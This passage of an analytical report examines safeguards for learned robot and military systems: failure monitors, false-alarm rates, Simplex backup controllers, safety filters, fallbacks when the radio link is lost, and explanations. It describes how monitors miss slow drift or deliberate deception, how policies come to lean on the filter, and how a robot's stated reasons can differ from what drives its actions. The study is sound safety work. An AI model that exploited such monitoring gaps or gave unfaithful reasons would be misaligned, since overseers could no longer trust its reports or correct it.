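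The proof assumes that the old and new journeys are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to the probabilities. If 99 journeys were on sand and the next is in snow, they are not exchangeable and the guarantee does not apply. An army can therefore rely on the guarantee in familiar conditions, but not in the unfamiliar ones the monitor is supposed to detect.

Xu and colleagues built FAIL-Detect, a failure detector that learns only from successful runs and uses a conformal threshold that changes during the task. In simulation, the best-performing detection score for each case averaged about 76% balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged). On a physical two-armed robot, the figure was about 74%. A developer who had to choose a score in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

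The researchers then crumpled the towel that the robot had to fold and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it. Most detectors did worse with thresholds calibrated under the old conditions, and some flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. Calibrating on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but an army cannot collect such runs before it deploys. Some of the alarms may have been reasonable, since the robot was often slow or jerky even when it succeeded.

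Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, found a similar problem in simulation. They set the threshold of a SAFE-style detector for 5% false alarms, but on new tasks the rate was 26.5%. In both studies the detectors raised too many alarms, which is safer than missing failures, but there is no guarantee that detectors will always err in this direction.

### Detection rates and warning times

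Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, estimate from a policy's internal activations how much of the task remains. The score is the difference between this estimate and the share that should remain at that time:

s_t = (estimated share remaining) − (1 − t/μ_T)

where μ_T is the average length of a successful run. Suppose the supply vehicle's journey normally takes 24 minutes. If the estimate after 12 minutes is that 80% of the task remains, the score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

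They compared this probe with other detectors on 600 simulated runs, half of them failures. SAFE's detectors also use internal activations, and the LSTM version has a memory of earlier steps. Robometer is a vision-language model with four billion parameters that estimates progress from video. The table gives the percentage of failures each detector had caught by each point in the run, when 5% of successful runs cause a false alarm.

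| Detector | First quarter | Halfway | Three quarters | End | Average point of first alarm (% of run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0 | 19 | 54 | 64 | 60 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0 | 8 | 41 | 77 | 75 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 11 | 37 | 59 | 72 | 53 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0 | 34 | 62 | 72 | 56 |

Each of the four detectors missed at least about a quarter of the failures, and none had caught more than 37% of them by the halfway point. SAFE-MLP caught the most overall but was the slowest.

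Bhardwaj and colleagues also trained detectors on three tasks and tested them on three others. On a measure where chance is 50%, a FAIL-Detect score fell from 90% to 63%, while the progress probe fell only from 91% to 90%. FAIL-Detect treats departures from its training runs as failures, so it can flag a new task as a failure even when the robot is doing it correctly. On a physical arm pouring coffee beans, the progress probe scored only 26%, well below chance, but 84% when that task was left out of its training. Such figures are unreliable with 20 runs per task.

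A monitor can also score highly for a trivial reason. All 262 failed runs that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recorded ended because time ran out, so a detector that only counted elapsed steps separated failures from successes perfectly. When they compared only the early parts of the runs, one monitor's score fell from 98% to 64%.

They also investigated whether alarms came early enough. They saved the simulator's state at regular intervals during failed runs, then restarted it repeatedly from each saved point. Only 14 of 66 failures had any point from which the policy had about an even chance of finishing unaided. The last such point typically came at step 44 of 220. A monitor that flagged a lack of movement caught 88% of the failures, but on average at step 133. This delay was not entirely due to the monitor, since alarms at random times also came too late in about 73% of the recoverable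 failures in the comparable tests.

In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) try to gain time by predicting the result of a proposed action before the robot carries it out. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), instead combines two detectors, one for erratic actions and one for steady actions that do not advance the task. Together they catch more kinds of failure, but their false alarms can also add up.

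### When most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 situation in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and that a monitor flags 95% of the unfamiliar situations and 2% of the rest. In 100,000 situations:

- 100 are unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are familiar, and the monitor flags 1,998 of them.

The share of correct alarms is

95 / (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5%

or about one in 22. The monitor's error rates are quite low, but there are so many familiar situations that its few mistakes on them outnumber its successes.

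If the supply vehicle assesses one situation every ten seconds, it will assess 144 on its 24-minute journey. It will raise about three false alarms per journey and encounter something unfamiliar on roughly one journey in seven. If false alarms occur independently, about 5% of journeys will have none. A vehicle that stops for every alarm will therefore stop on almost every journey, perhaps within range of enemy drones. An operator supervising ten such vehicles would receive more than one false alarm a minute and a correct alarm about every 18 minutes, and might start dismissing them all.

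Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more unfamiliar situations. For half the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%. The monitor could instead raise an alarm only after two flags in a row. If its errors were independent, this would raise the share of correct alarms to 69% and lower the detection rate only to 90%. But successive images are closely related, as Sinha and colleagues stress, so a shadow that causes one false flag will probably cause another. Waiting for a second flag also uses time that the vehicle may need for braking.

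False alarms matter too. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assumed that resetting the robot costs as much as ten successful runs, and that 11 to 14% of runs fail, as in their simulations. Even a detector that identified every failure immediately could interrupt only 2 to 3.3% of successful runs before having no monitor became cheaper. If only one run in a thousand failed, the same formula would give a limit of about 0.02%. These costs are assumptions, and a supply vehicle that can pause for ten seconds and drive on could tolerate many more false alarms.

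The monitor becomes more informative when conditions change. If one situation in ten is unfamiliar, perhaps because snow has started to fall, 84% of its alarms are correct, and the share of situations it flags rises from about 2% to 11%. A commander may therefore learn more from a sudden increase in alarms than from a single alarm.

### What a monitor cannot detect

These calculations assume a 95% detection rate, but nobody can measure the rate for everything unfamiliar, because there is no complete collection of unfamiliar things from which to draw a representative sample. Testers can collect images of snow, fog and dust and find that the monitor flags 95% of them, but they still would not know how it responds to smoke from burning tyres or to a vehicle that the enemy has not yet shown.

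Errors also occur on inputs that look normal, such as the badly learned traffic sign or an enemy truck that friendly soldiers have captured. Sinha and colleagues observe that methods for detecting anomalies and estimating uncertainty generally apply only to covariate shifts, but the captured truck is a concept shift.

A monitor that checks one input at a time has difficulty detecting slow drift. Suppose familiar images have an average score of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the threshold is 1.5. If a loosening camera bracket raises the average to 1.1, few images will cross the threshold. The average over 400 independent images would easily reveal the change, because its standard error is 0.01. But if the developers keep updating the baseline with recent images, the baseline will come to include the effect of the loose bracket, and the monitor will not detect it. A camera monitor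 may also miss worn brakes, since they change how the vehicle moves but not its camera images.

Deliberate deception is harder to detect than natural change. An enemy can try to make a dangerous situation look ordinary, or create harmless but strange situations to halt robots that are designed to stop in unfamiliar conditions. A monitor's detection rate on natural changes is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work against an enemy who is trying to defeat it.

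These objections show that a robot cannot always recognise the limits of its training. Monitors are still useful, because a robot that detects half of the dangerous situations that are new to it is safer than one that detects none, as long as its false alarms do not create worse dangers.

### Monitoring for harm

A monitor may only need to recognise the unfamiliar conditions that lead to harm. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that fails to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed and a nearby tree. Missing the bird hardly matters, but missing the tree could cause a crash. They argue that engineers should judge uncertainty by its effect on the whole robot and its task. Even a familiar kind of input can be dangerous if it is so rare that the network has learned it poorly.

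This changes what the monitor should measure. The supply vehicle could compare the camera's label with the lidar distances, or check whether braking slows it as much as expected. Weak braking is a reason for concern whether the cause is ice, mud or a worn brake pad, so nobody has to list the causes in advance. The progress probe works partly in this way, because it responds to a lack of progress rather than to novelty. Such a monitor can ignore unfamiliar birds and so avoid many false alarms.

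However, the monitor has to predict harm in conditions where its predictions may be unreliable. Dangerous situations are also rarer than unfamiliar ones. If 1 situation in 1,000 is unfamiliar and only one in ten of those is dangerous, the monitor has to detect 1 situation in 10,000, so it needs a much lower false-alarm rate for its alarms to be worth acting on.

Recognising unfamiliar conditions during operation works better as a safeguard for movement than for choosing targets. A slipping vehicle produces physical signs of trouble, often before anyone gets hurt. But a drone that has mistaken an ambulance for a military truck may show no sign of the mistake before it strikes, because it can still fly normally and on schedule, with all its sensors in agreement.

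### A standard for reporting uncertainty

Whatever the method, its result must reach the people and programs that rely on it. Major Ayla Reed, in *Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), proposed that the Pentagon adopt a military standard requiring every piece of information in its digital systems to carry a measure of its uncertainty. She would apply this to ordinary equipment as well as AI, for example to the device that reads fault codes on an F-16. Later programs would combine the figures according to

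y ± u(y) = f(x₁ ± u₁, x₂ ± u₂, …, x_n ± u_n)

where each input x_i has an uncertainty u_i, and u(y) is the resulting uncertainty of the output y.

Commanders would decide in advance how much certainty each kind of action requires. In Reed's example, a program matches sensor data to objects in space. Above 95% certainty, it may update the official catalogue automatically. Between 75 and 95%, it must look for a match in signals intelligence that is more than 75% certain, or ask a human to verify the result. Reed argues such limits would help operators know what they may leave to a machine, and help officials avoid paying for autonomy that policy does not allow.

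A common format for confidence figures would make the source of an error easier to find, but it would not make the figures accurate. The missile detector would still have reported 90% confidence in its wrong answers, and other programs would have passed that figure on.

Combining certainty figures is also harder than the formula suggests, because the result depends on whether errors tend to occur together. Suppose a drone's report depends on a working sensor, a genuine video stream and a correct label, each with 98% certainty. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 94%. If they always occur together, it is 98%. A rule requiring 95% certainty would let the drone act alone only in the second case.

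The standard would therefore need rules about how developers test their figures and about which errors are likely to occur together. It could require developers to list the calibration conditions alongside each figure. An officer in Norway could then see that a drone's 95% figure came from tests in the desert.

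## Backup controllers that limit a learned controller

A monitor's alarm prevents accidents only if something acts on it. In run-time assurance, a simpler, verified controller overrides the learned one before the robot leaves a safe region. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, compare this to always keeping a "Plan B". A working override can keep the robot safe even when its network is unsafe, although they add that the override does not remove the need for some confidence in the network.

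### The Simplex architecture

The usual form is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, when engineers wanted to try out new control software on running machines without having to trust it. It has four parts:

1. The primary controller proposes an action. Here it is a learned policy π, but it can also be a human pilot.
2. The backup controller π_B computes a safe action for the current state, such as full braking.
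3. The monitor predicts whether the proposed action would take the robot out of the safe set C.
4. The switch passes on the proposed action if the robot would stay in C, and the backup's action if it would not.

In the notation of the closed loop, leaving out disturbances, the switching rule is

a_t = π(o_t) if g(s_t, π(o_t)) ∈ C, otherwise a_t = π_B(s_t)

The safe set is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but no brakes can stop it in time. A state belongs in C only if the backup can keep the robot in C from there:

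g(s, π_B(s)) ∈ C for every s in C

A robot that starts in C stays in C, because the switch accepts only actions that keep it there and the backup can always supply one. This holds whatever the network outputs, so developers can replace the network without repeating the proof.

Engineers can calculate C in advance, but this is very hard for complicated vehicles. Alternatively, the on-board computer can simulate the backup controller from the next state and check that it brings the robot to a state it can remain in, such as parked or flying in a circle. The further ahead the computer has to simulate, the less accurate the prediction. Engineers also have to decide when the learned controller regains control. If it does so as soon as the danger passes, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which wears out brakes and steering.

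### A braking example

Suppose a vehicle is driving at v = 10 m/s towards a fallen tree. Its brakes take effect after a delay τ of 0.3 s and then slow it by b = 4 m/s². To stop, it needs

vτ + v²/(2b) = 3 + 12.5 = 15.5 m

The safe set contains every combination of speed and free distance in which the distance is at least this long. The monitor therefore switches to the backup, which brakes fully, when 15.5 m remain.

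Now suppose the camera network overstates the free distance by 5 m. When the monitor switches, the tree is only 10.5 m away. The vehicle covers 3 m during the delay and has 7.5 m left for braking, so its speed at the tree is

√(10² − 2 × 4 × 7.5) = √40 ≈ 6.3 m/s

or about 23 km/h. The backup worked as designed, and the proof is still valid, but the distance it relied on was wrong. An override does not free a robot from its learned perception if the monitor takes its measurements from the same network.

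A separate lidar or radar would help, and so would a margin on the reported distance. If the engineers allow for a 5 m error, the vehicle brakes when the network reports 20.5 m. This margin slows the vehicle in cluttered places. When the network reports 15.5 m, the vehicle may drive at only about 8 m/s instead of 10.

Braking can also be weaker than assumed. If ice halves the deceleration to 2 m/s², the vehicle needs 28 m to stop, and if it starts braking 15.5 m from the tree, it hits the tree at about 7 m/s. Engineers can define C for the worst grip they expect, but the vehicle will then drive slowly on dry sand too.

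### Small corrections instead of a switch

A control barrier function allows a gentler intervention. It is a function h(s) that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The robot may take only actions that satisfy

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. At the edge, it may not fall at all, so the robot cannot cross. At each moment, a program called a safety filter picks the action closest to the learned controller's proposal among those that meet the condition.

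For the braking vehicle, ignoring the delay, h is the free distance minus v²/8. With α(h) = h, the condition limits the acceleration to at most 4(h/v − 1). At 10 m/s this gives:

| Free distance (m) | h (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 42.5 | 30 | 8 (no limit in practice) |
| 22.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 17.5 | 5 | −2 |
| 12.5 | 0 | −4 |

A Simplex switch would not override the learned controller until 12.5 m, when it would brake fully. The filter prevents acceleration at 22.5 m and requires half braking at 17.5 m.

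Researchers disagree about whether barrier methods avoid rapid switching in practice. Hobbs and colleagues write that these methods eliminate the rapid switching of Simplex systems but need more computing. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists rapid switching as a problem with barrier filters, and favours Simplex for machines with little computing power. Both may be right, because the mathematics assumes continuous correction while a real computer updates its commands at intervals. The extra computing may make Simplex the better choice for a small drone.

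### Training with the filter on

Developers can leave a filter on while a policy learns by trial and error, to prevent crashes during training, but the policy may then come to depend on the filter. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 agents under different arrangements to balance a pendulum or dock a simulated spacecraft (*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, 2022). The table shows how often agents trained with one type of Simplex filter docked successfully.

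| Task and training | Filter on in the test (%) | Filter off in the test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2D docking, no penalty for interventions | 92 | 34 |
| 2D docking, penalty for interventions | 73 | 46 |
| 3D docking, no penalty for interventions | 50 | 44 |
| 3D docking, penalty for interventions | 89 | 92 |

In two dimensions, many agents learned to leave the braking to the filter. A small penalty for each intervention made this less likely but did not rule it out, and an agent's random starting point partly determined whether it came to depend on the filter. When tested without a filter, the agents that most consistently performed best were those that had trained without one and were penalized for breaking the safety limits.

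*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a benefit from the filter. The paper's policies choose both an action and how long to wait before the next one, and longer waits reduce communication. Without the filter and its penalty, a simulated quadcopter's average wait fell from 0.28 to 0.22 seconds, and its deviation from the desired state tripled on one measure.

These results are compatible, because Hamilton and colleagues asked how well a policy performs alone, while *Learning When to Act* treats the policy and filter as one system. A military vehicle would normally keep its filter, so the combined performance matters more. But a policy's dependence on the filter makes perception errors more dangerous. If the policy has learned to drive at full speed until the filter brakes, a 5 m error in the reported distance can cause a crash at any obstacle. A policy that slows down by itself would often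 avoid a crash despite the same error.

### Ground-collision avoidance in fighters

The best evidence that an automatic override can save lives comes from aircraft flown by humans. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, as Hobbs and colleagues recount. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

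Auto GCAS is a Simplex system. It predicts the path of its recovery manoeuvre, compares this path with stored terrain data, and takes over when the path is about to meet the terrain. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that it has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which makes the system, reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots on its page *Auto GCAS*. The figures may differ only because the two sources were written at different times. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, but a list of rescues cannot confirm that figure because it leaves out the crashes the system failed to prevent.

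The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots therefore dived at the ground and recovered when they no longer felt comfortable, and the designers used the results to decide that Auto GCAS should act only in the last 1.5 seconds before a recovery would become impossible. The system also stays inactive during landing and refuelling, and when a system it depends on has failed, since a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground.

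The ground is an unusually easy hazard to avoid because it does not move, it is on the map, and one manoeuvre nearly always works. A drone avoiding other drones or a vehicle avoiding people has none of these advantages.

### The X-62A

There is less evidence for learned controllers. In DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, a team led by Collins Aerospace simulated a defect in the learned component of a Boeing taxiing system, and the run-time monitoring system intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

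DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme used the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. Learned software first flew the aircraft in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. In dogfights against a crewed F-16, the team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could switch off the AI but never had to during the dogfights.

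The aircraft also had an automatic backup, which engineers first proved in the late 1990s. The Air Current describes "safety trips" that monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said this system let the team update an AI agent and fly it again within hours without airworthiness problems.

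The flights are good evidence that this arrangement makes it safe to test learned software, but much weaker evidence that the software itself is safe. Kohler does not report how often the trips disconnected the AI, and The Air Current describes the conditions in which it had control as "tightly constrained". The team kept changing the software, so the 21 flights were not repeated trials of one program. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that all 21 took place before the dogfights, so the number of dogfight flights is unclear. Officials declined to say how often the AI won, but the ACE programme manager, Ryan Hefron, told Defense News (2024) that the purpose was to demonstrate safe testing.

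In Have Remy, a later X-62A project, test-pilot students and Lockheed Martin used billions of simulated missions to train AI agents to evade missiles, then flew the agents. The Aviationist (2026) reports that the students also gave feedback on new algorithms that monitor how well an agent reproduces its simulated performance in flight. In another project, Have Holidays, engineers evaluated safety rules intended to keep autonomous aircraft within their limits.

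A safety pilot also sat in the Gripen during Centaur's flights in 2025. The US Air Force's YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A have no pilot on board, so their software must bring the aircraft to safety itself or reach an operator by radio, and the radio link may be lost in war.

### When the link is lost

Designers therefore program remotely supervised robots to switch to a preset behaviour if no valid message arrives for a set time. Five such behaviours are common.

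| Behaviour | What it requires | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return | A position estimate and enough energy | Jamming may also block satellite navigation |
| Loiter | Clear airspace and enough energy | The battery or fuel runs out, so another fallback is needed |
| Land | Clear ground below | The aircraft may come down on people or fall into enemy hands |
| Stop | A place where the robot harms nobody and is not exposed | The robot may block a road or become a target |
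| Abort the attack | A way to cancel it and somewhere to go afterwards | A one-way drone still carries its explosive |

Something as simple as wind can stop a drone from returning. Suppose a drone with ten minutes of battery flies at an airspeed of 20 m/s and sets out with a tailwind of 8 m/s. After five minutes it has covered 8.4 km. Against the wind, its ground speed is only 12 m/s, so the return would take almost 12 minutes, but only five minutes of battery remain. The software therefore has to use the measured wind to calculate the point of no return instead of assuming that the drone can get back on half its battery.

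If the drone waits 30 seconds to react after losing the signal, it flies 600 m without supervision, but a two-second wait may make it turn back repeatedly in hilly country where peaks block the signal, as at Fort Irwin. An enemy with a jammer can also trigger the fallback, perhaps in many robots at once. A commander could reduce these problems by setting a different fallback for each stretch of the route, such as "continue" in a narrow lane and "return" in open desert.

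If the link fails, the software on many Ukrainian drones completes the attack instead of aborting it. At 20 m/s, the last 1,000 metres take 50 seconds. The attack stays within what the human approved only if, during that time, the software keeps tracking the right object and nobody else arrives.

### Whether a safe state exists

Run-time assurance assumes that the robot has a safe course of action available. The largest possible safe set contains every state from which at least one course of action avoids harm permanently. If the robot is outside this set, no backup controller can keep it safe, however carefully engineers have verified the controller.

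Hovering over a crowd is not a lasting safe state for a drone because the battery runs down, and landing there would hurt people. While its motors work, the drone can fly clear before landing. If they fail at a height of 50 m while it is moving at 10 m/s, it falls for 3.2 seconds and lands up to 32 m further on, ignoring air resistance. A backup controller can protect against this by keeping the drone more than 32 m from the people in front of it at that height and speed. But if the mission requires flying over the crowd, there is no safe state after a motor failure, and only a change to the drone or the mission would help, such as a parachute or another route.

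A boat that stops in a shipping lane relies on other crews to avoid it. The Navy's boats that idled during the May 2025 test became a hazard in this way. Leaving the lane on a slow, steady course, with lights and a radio warning, is often safer than stopping. A cargo ship at 15 knots takes a little over four minutes to cover two kilometres, and in that time a boat that can still make 5 m/s could travel 1.3 km. If the engine has failed, the boat can only warn others and wait for a tow.

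The vehicle under fire is the hardest case. If its monitor reports that the camera network has become unreliable, stopping could mean losing the vehicle, and driving on could kill a soldier. Reversing along its own tracks may be the best option because that ground was clear a minute ago, though somebody may have stepped onto it since. Every option carries some risk, so the software needs a ranking of harms.

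Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that safety often requires weighing risks, and mention an aircraft design that avoids the most critical danger first, even if the aircraft then crosses a forbidden boundary. Most people would agree that hitting the ground is worse than crossing a boundary. Before the vehicle sets out, a commander or government has to answer the moral and legal question of how much risk to a bystander a load of ammunition justifies.

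In an attack, the fairly safe option is usually not to strike, but the monitor may fail to detect when that option is needed. A backup controller can enforce a permitted area, a time limit and a minimum distance from a listed hospital, because software can measure all of these if the drone's position is known. But a drone that mistakes an ambulance for a military truck inside the permitted area could strike it without breaking any of these limits, so the backup controller would not intervene.

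### Adapting the controller outside its operating conditions

A safe set calculated for some conditions may be wrong in others, so some researchers adapt it during the mission. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* proposes building safe regions for several candidate controllers at run time, according to the context. In the braking example, a vehicle that measured a deceleration of only 2 m/s² could raise the stopping distance it assumes from 15.5 to 28 m. To take that measurement, it would need to brake gently on the new surface before it met an obstacle there.

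Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, adapt an autonomous ship's controller when conditions go beyond its design. Their method, SAVE, works roughly as follows:

1. Before deployment, engineers divide the operating conditions into situations, such as "many small vessels nearby, short time to collision". From tests they estimate how often each situation leads to another or to a failure.
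2. At sea, the software updates these probabilities. It then calculates the chance of a failure within the next 50 situations and compares it with a limit.
3. If the chance is too high, the software finds the situation that exceeds the limit by most and treats it as a barrier that the ship must not go past. In the case study, this means an emergency stop.
4. It recalculates and repeats until the ship meets the limits or too many situations are blocked.

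In a simplified simulation with 20 variants, SAVE met the requirements in 14, while a fixed controller failed in all of them. The adaptation did not need a new network, which would have been impractical at sea.

However, the limits were extremely loose. The chance of a near-collision within 50 situations only had to stay below 95%. The guarantee also applies to the estimated probabilities, which may be inaccurate in situations the ship has rarely or never met. Vázquez and colleagues represented unforeseen conditions by randomly changing these probabilities, but such changes are easier to handle than a kind of vessel missing from the list. The ship must also correctly classify nearby vessels and estimate the time to collision. An error in either would give SAVE false information, as the 5 m error did to the braking monitor. Finally, SAVE depends on the emergency stop being safe, which it may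 not be in a busy shipping lane.

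## What explanations of a robot's behaviour are good for

A backup controller can keep a vehicle out of a ditch even if nobody knows why the learned controller steered towards it, but people still want explanations, for different purposes. Developers look for faults they can repair before the robot enters service. A commander needs to predict what it will do on tomorrow's mission. An operator may have a few seconds to judge whether a single output, such as a label on a video image, is right. An accident investigator has weeks to work with a recording of what the robot sensed and, often, good evidence of what was actually there. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides on DARPA research he managed, Turek adds policymakers and regulators, who need to know whether a pattern of decisions is defensible.

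A wrong explanation does more damage in some of these uses than in others. Developers and investigators can check an explanation by changing the input and running the network again, but an operator with only a few seconds has to judge it by how plausible it sounds.

### Explanation, interpretability and transparency

An explanation is an account, given to somebody, of why a system did something or tends to do things of that kind. Interpretability is a property of the system itself. A system is interpretable if a person can examine it and follow how it gets from input to output, as an engineer can with a braking rule that uses only speed and distance. Transparency is how much of a system its users and inspectors are allowed to see, including its software, training data and known limits. If a company published every parameter of a large network, the network would be very transparent, but nobody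 would be able to interpret it.

Being able to explain a robot's behaviour is not the same as being able to predict it. A convoy commander can plan around a vehicle that has stopped at every one of 500 concrete bridges, even if nobody knows why it stops. A replay may fully explain a crash, for instance by showing that sunlight reflected off a puddle made the network miss a rock, without helping anyone predict the next crash.

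### Six ways to explain an unnecessary stop

Suppose the supply vehicle stops on a clear track late in the afternoon. The log shows that its camera network labelled the ground ahead "ditch", with a score of 0.90, but the supposed ditch is the shadow of a pylon.

A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of the image that mattered most to the label. One way to make it is to cover the image with a grey square, one position i at a time, and record how far the score falls:

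importance_i = p_ditch(x) − p_ditch(x with position i covered)

If covering the edge of the shadow lowers the score to 0.20, and covering the sky lowers it only to 0.88, the map will be bright at the shadow and dark at the sky. Other methods calculate how sensitive the score is to each pixel. Both approaches show the developer which parts of the image affected the score, but not whether the network reacted to the shadow's darkness, shape or position.

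A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. The software looks for the closest input x′ that the network f labels differently:

min distance(x, x′)  subject to  f(x′) = "track"

The closest image, in terms of pixels, that would have changed the robot's decision may differ from the original only by faint speckles, which is no use to a soldier. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) note that people want an answer about clothing or shadows, while the network's input consists of pixels. There are also too many possible answers. The vehicle might have driven on if the shadow had been lighter, narrower or further away. Druce and colleagues recall a philosophers' example in which flowers die because nobody watered them. They would have lived if the Queen of England had watered them, but we blame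 the gardener. Programming a computer to select the relevant cause in this way is still an unsolved problem.

For a commander, one stop matters less than the general pattern. A policy summary shows her a small selection of recorded situations and what the robot did in each. Developers can choose the situations where the action makes the most difference. If Q(s, a) is the total reward expected after action a in state s, they rank the states by

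max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

An open plain scores low because any direction will do, while the edge of a ditch scores high. Twenty clips might include several of the robot stopping at shadows, and someone watching them could then expect more such stops in the late afternoon. Turek reports a related success in medicine, where software selected examples to teach radiologists how an algorithm diagnosed a collapsed lung. The radiologists could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the patient's condition. But the clips come from past drives, so a summary made from desert recordings doesn't show how the robot behaves in snow.

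A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates the network. To build one, researchers experiment with the network and fit an understandable approximation to its answers, such as "stop if a dark patch wider than a metre lies within 20 metres". DARPA's researchers called this approach model induction. Suppose this rule agrees with the network on 97% of images. At ten images a second, the two would still disagree about once every three seconds, possibly on the images that matter for safety.

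Researchers can also look inside the network by comparing its internal activations e for images with and without shadows and looking for a direction v that separates the two groups. If they find one, the network contains information about shadows, but it might not use that information. One of the simulated arm policies, for example, received reports of its own position and seemed to ignore them. To test whether the network uses the shadow information, the researchers replace e with e + cv, where c is a number they choose, and run the rest of the network. If the score for "ditch" rises with c, shadows influence the label.

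Finally, a language-based robot model can write or speak a reason, such as "There is a ditch ahead, so I am stopping." This kind of explanation is the easiest to understand. In this case, though, there is no ditch. The explanation repeats the robot's mistake, and a soldier who cannot see the track would have no reason to doubt it.

### Heat maps that hardly depend on the network

A saliency map that highlights the right object is not always evidence that the network works properly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes a parameter-randomisation test, which replaces the network's trained parameters with random numbers, one layer after another, and draws the map again. The scrambled network no longer contains what it learned about ditches, so its map should look different. The paper found that some existing methods produce maps that depend neither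 on the network nor on the data it learned from. It compares these maps with the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in any photograph without training. Such a method could outline the pylon's shadow, and this would look like a sensible explanation even if the network had not used the shadow.

Later papers have questioned their conclusions. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran experiments on simple tasks of their own and argue that some of the original results may come from the choice of test tasks. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a failed test does not prove that a method ignores the parameters in general, because a network's structure can produce plausible maps for certain combinations of method and task. Some methods also pass the test. In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods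 for Model Interpretability* (2020), the maps became less similar to the original as the researchers randomised more layers. When they removed the highlighted pixels from the training images and trained new classifiers, accuracy dropped steeply, so those pixels mattered for classification.

The dispute is about how far the failures generalise, and it does not make an untested heat map trustworthy. An army can run the randomisation test on its own network with images it already has. Even a map that passes has limited value to an operator, because if a drone's network labels an ambulance as a military truck, an accurate map will highlight the ambulance just as it would highlight a real truck.

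### Reasons that a robot writes down

Some vision-language-action models write a short text z before each action a. For an observation o, such a policy works in two steps:

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) π(a | z, o)

The last term contains both o and z, so the policy can choose its action from the camera image without using its own text. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, therefore separate functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy selected the action. In their example, a car changes lanes and gives a fallen tree as the reason. If somebody edits the tree out of the image, a policy with faithful reasoning should keep the car in its lane.

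One study compared two versions of a driving model on 200 scenes, one from before and one from after reinforcement learning had improved its steering. An annotator judged whether each version's explanatory text fitted the scene. After the training, the planned path was often closer to the human driver's even where the text had not changed or had become worse. Two hundred scenes split into several categories are too few to measure how strongly text and driving are linked, but they are enough to show that better driving does not guarantee better reasons.

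Foutter and colleagues then trained a second model to score whether the scene description, the justification and the manoeuvre were consistent, and rewarded the driving policy for consistency. The policy scored 4% higher on their faithfulness measure than the best existing method, and 18% higher than a policy trained on path error alone. It also responded 1.6 times better to edited scenes than a leading policy. They acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it. A policy could produce consistent text every time and still compute its actions in some other way.

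Changing a robot's reasoning text directly tests whether the text affects its actions. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, found that when a simulated robot had received a wrong instruction, supplying the correct reasoning text recovered 47.8 percentage points of lost success but left the success rate 38 points below normal. The text therefore influenced this policy's actions without fully determining them. *Fast ECoT* (2025) stops the reasoning after a given number of steps, makes the policy act, and compares the action with the one it takes after the full text. With no reasoning at all, the difference was small. The paper attributes this to the developers having built the policy from an older model that acts without reasoning.

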